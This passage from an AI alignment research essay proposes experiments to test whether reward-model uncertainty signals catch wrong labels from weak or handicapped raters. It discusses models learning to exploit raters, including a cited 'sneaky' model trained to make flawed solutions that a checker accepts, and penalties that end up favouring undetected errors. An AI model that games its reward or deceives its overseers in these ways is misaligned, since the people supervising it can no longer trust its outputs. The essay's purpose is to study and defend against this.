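Ten consultancies per pilot are too few to measure accuracy well, since a judge with a true accuracy of 75% would get at least nine out of ten right about a quarter of the time. The more useful finding is that raters who know nothing about a subject may still produce few wrong labels if the model cannot make its wrong answers convincing. Current models are much better at programming, so hard problems should now be less of an obstacle. As the team suggested, arguing well for a false answer may still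 require a model without the usual safety training.

### Gaps that already exist

An experimenter does not need to handicap raters if an AI system already outperforms them on a task with known answers. Medical diagnosis could be such a task. If an AI system diagnoses difficult cases correctly more often than general physicians do, the physicians can act as raters and the confirmed diagnoses as true labels.

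A physician who rated the system's answers by comparing them with their own diagnosis would reject many correct ones. But recognising a good diagnosis is usually easier than coming up with one, so the label gap would probably be smaller than the difference in diagnostic accuracy suggests.

Using physicians as raters would avoid several of the biases described above. They would not know which cases were beyond them, their errors would come from real training and habits, and the true diagnosis would not depend on their opinion. But published cases may have appeared in the AI system's training text. The physicians could also understand the right diagnosis once someone explained it, so they would lack knowledge more than concepts.

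In board games, raters come closer to really lacking the concepts they need. Cotra mentioned AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go better than any person, and suggested developing tools to help professional players learn from it. To test uncertainty, professionals could choose between pairs of moves while a strong program supplied the true labels. AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself rather than from human games, which removes the problem of leakage. However, Go positions have little in common with the essays, plans and programs that most raters judge.

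Some true answers also become known later. Cotra proposed comparing a stock-picking model trained on experts' feedback with one trained on what prices did over the following year. She also suggested giving both ordinary people and top analysts the best available assistance and checking whether the two groups produce models that behave alike. If the models differ, at least one group's supervision is failing, but both groups could still have made the same mistakes if the models behave alike.

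Burns and colleagues also suggest having third-grade children, about eight years old, supervise the strongest current models to check whether the results resemble those from weak-model raters. A child comparing two solutions to an algebra problem lacks the necessary concepts and may not realise it, while any competent adult can supply the true label. This seems the closest human equivalent of Saunders's case among the proposals here, although the child could learn algebra within a few years.

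Experimenters who want harder material can use the five datasets in *FindTheFlaws*, which cover medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban. Experts have either confirmed that each solution is correct or marked where it goes wrong, which would let an experimenter check whether a rater rejected a solution for the right reason. Recchia and colleagues found that current models differ in how well they criticise these solutions, so a model that does badly on one dataset could act as the rater for a stronger model. On some of the tasks, experts still did better than the best model. Some of the flaws are artificial, because the researchers asked models to insert mistakes, which people then reviewed and sometimes rewrote.

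### A stronger experiment

The following design tries to address these biases together. It uses programming tasks because experimenters can apply every handicap to the same pairs of programs and get the true labels from a full set of tests.

| Handicap | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden information | One of four program files missing | Two files missing | Three files missing |
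| Limited time (people) | 60 minutes | 10 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Weaker model as rater | Slightly smaller than the reward model | Much smaller | Smallest that beats guessing |
| Programmed flaw | Ignores the largest test input | Ignores all large inputs | Runs only the two simplest tests |

The experimenter trains a separate reward model for each of the twelve conditions and gives all of them the complete programs. The three levels of severity show whether a signal gets worse as the raters get worse. If its AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.70 to 0.60, a developer with even weaker raters could reasonably expect an AUROC below 0.60. Burns and colleagues ask whether researchers could reliably extrapolate errors over a much wider range, which three points would only begin to answer.

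The experimenter chooses the signal and its threshold using three of the four handicaps, then tests them once on the fourth. Limited time is a good one to hold out because it is the only handicap in the table that requires people. A signal that works only on programmed flaws or small models' mistakes would probably fail this test, before a developer had relied on it.

The programmed flaws ensure that some errors are systematic. For comparison, the experimenter should also flip the same number of true labels at random. If a signal detects the random errors but not the systematic ones, a headline result that combined the two would be misleading.

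None of these handicaps removes a concept from the rater. An experimenter could try to remove one by training a weak model on text that leaves out a whole subject, such as how a program's running time grows with the size of its input. That model might then prefer a slow program with clear comments. Filtering the text thoroughly would be difficult, and the experimenter could remove only concepts that people already have, but the rater would have no information showing what it was missing.

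The experimenter then trains a programming model to score highly on each reward model, collects its new programs, and has the same handicapped raters label them. Comparing the AUROC before and after this training shows whether the signal persists when a model learns to exploit the rater. *FindTheFlaws* describes a harsher version by Kirchner and colleagues, who trained a "sneaky" model to produce flawed solutions that a checker would accept.

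Part of this training should use the uncertainty signal, since developers may want to penalise outputs that the reward model is unsure about. Suppose they subtract the uncertainty from the score. A correct program with a score of 1.0 and an uncertainty of 0.2 ends up with 0.8. A wrong program with a score of 2.0 and an uncertainty of 1.2 also ends up with 0.8, so the penalty has removed its advantage. But a wrong program with a score of 1.5 and an uncertainty of 0.1 ends up with 1.4, higher than both. Training would then favour the errors that the signal misses, so a signal that worked well for finding wrong labels could become much less useful as a penalty.

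The results have to count both missed errors and false alarms. In a separate comment on the forum, Saunders recommended studying tasks where both matter, because otherwise a very low threshold for flagging labels is hard to beat. A developer could catch every mistake by flagging every label, but that would save no work.

The test sets need to be fairly large. With 20 wrong labels and 80 right ones, a measured AUROC of 0.70 has a margin of error of about ±0.14 by a standard approximation, which may be too wide to distinguish a useful signal from a poor one. With 200 wrong labels and 800 right ones, the margin is about ±0.04.

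The experiment's largest requirement is human time. Labelling 1,000 pairs once under each of the three time limits would take up to about 1,220 hours, 1,000 of them for the 60-minute condition. Training the reward models would require many more labels, which the experimenter could generate with a program fitted to a sample of people's verdicts, much as Wen and colleagues imitated hurried programmers. The human labels could then be saved for the final test. The programmed and weak-model conditions should come first because they need no human raters, and a signal that fails on them does not justify the human labelling.
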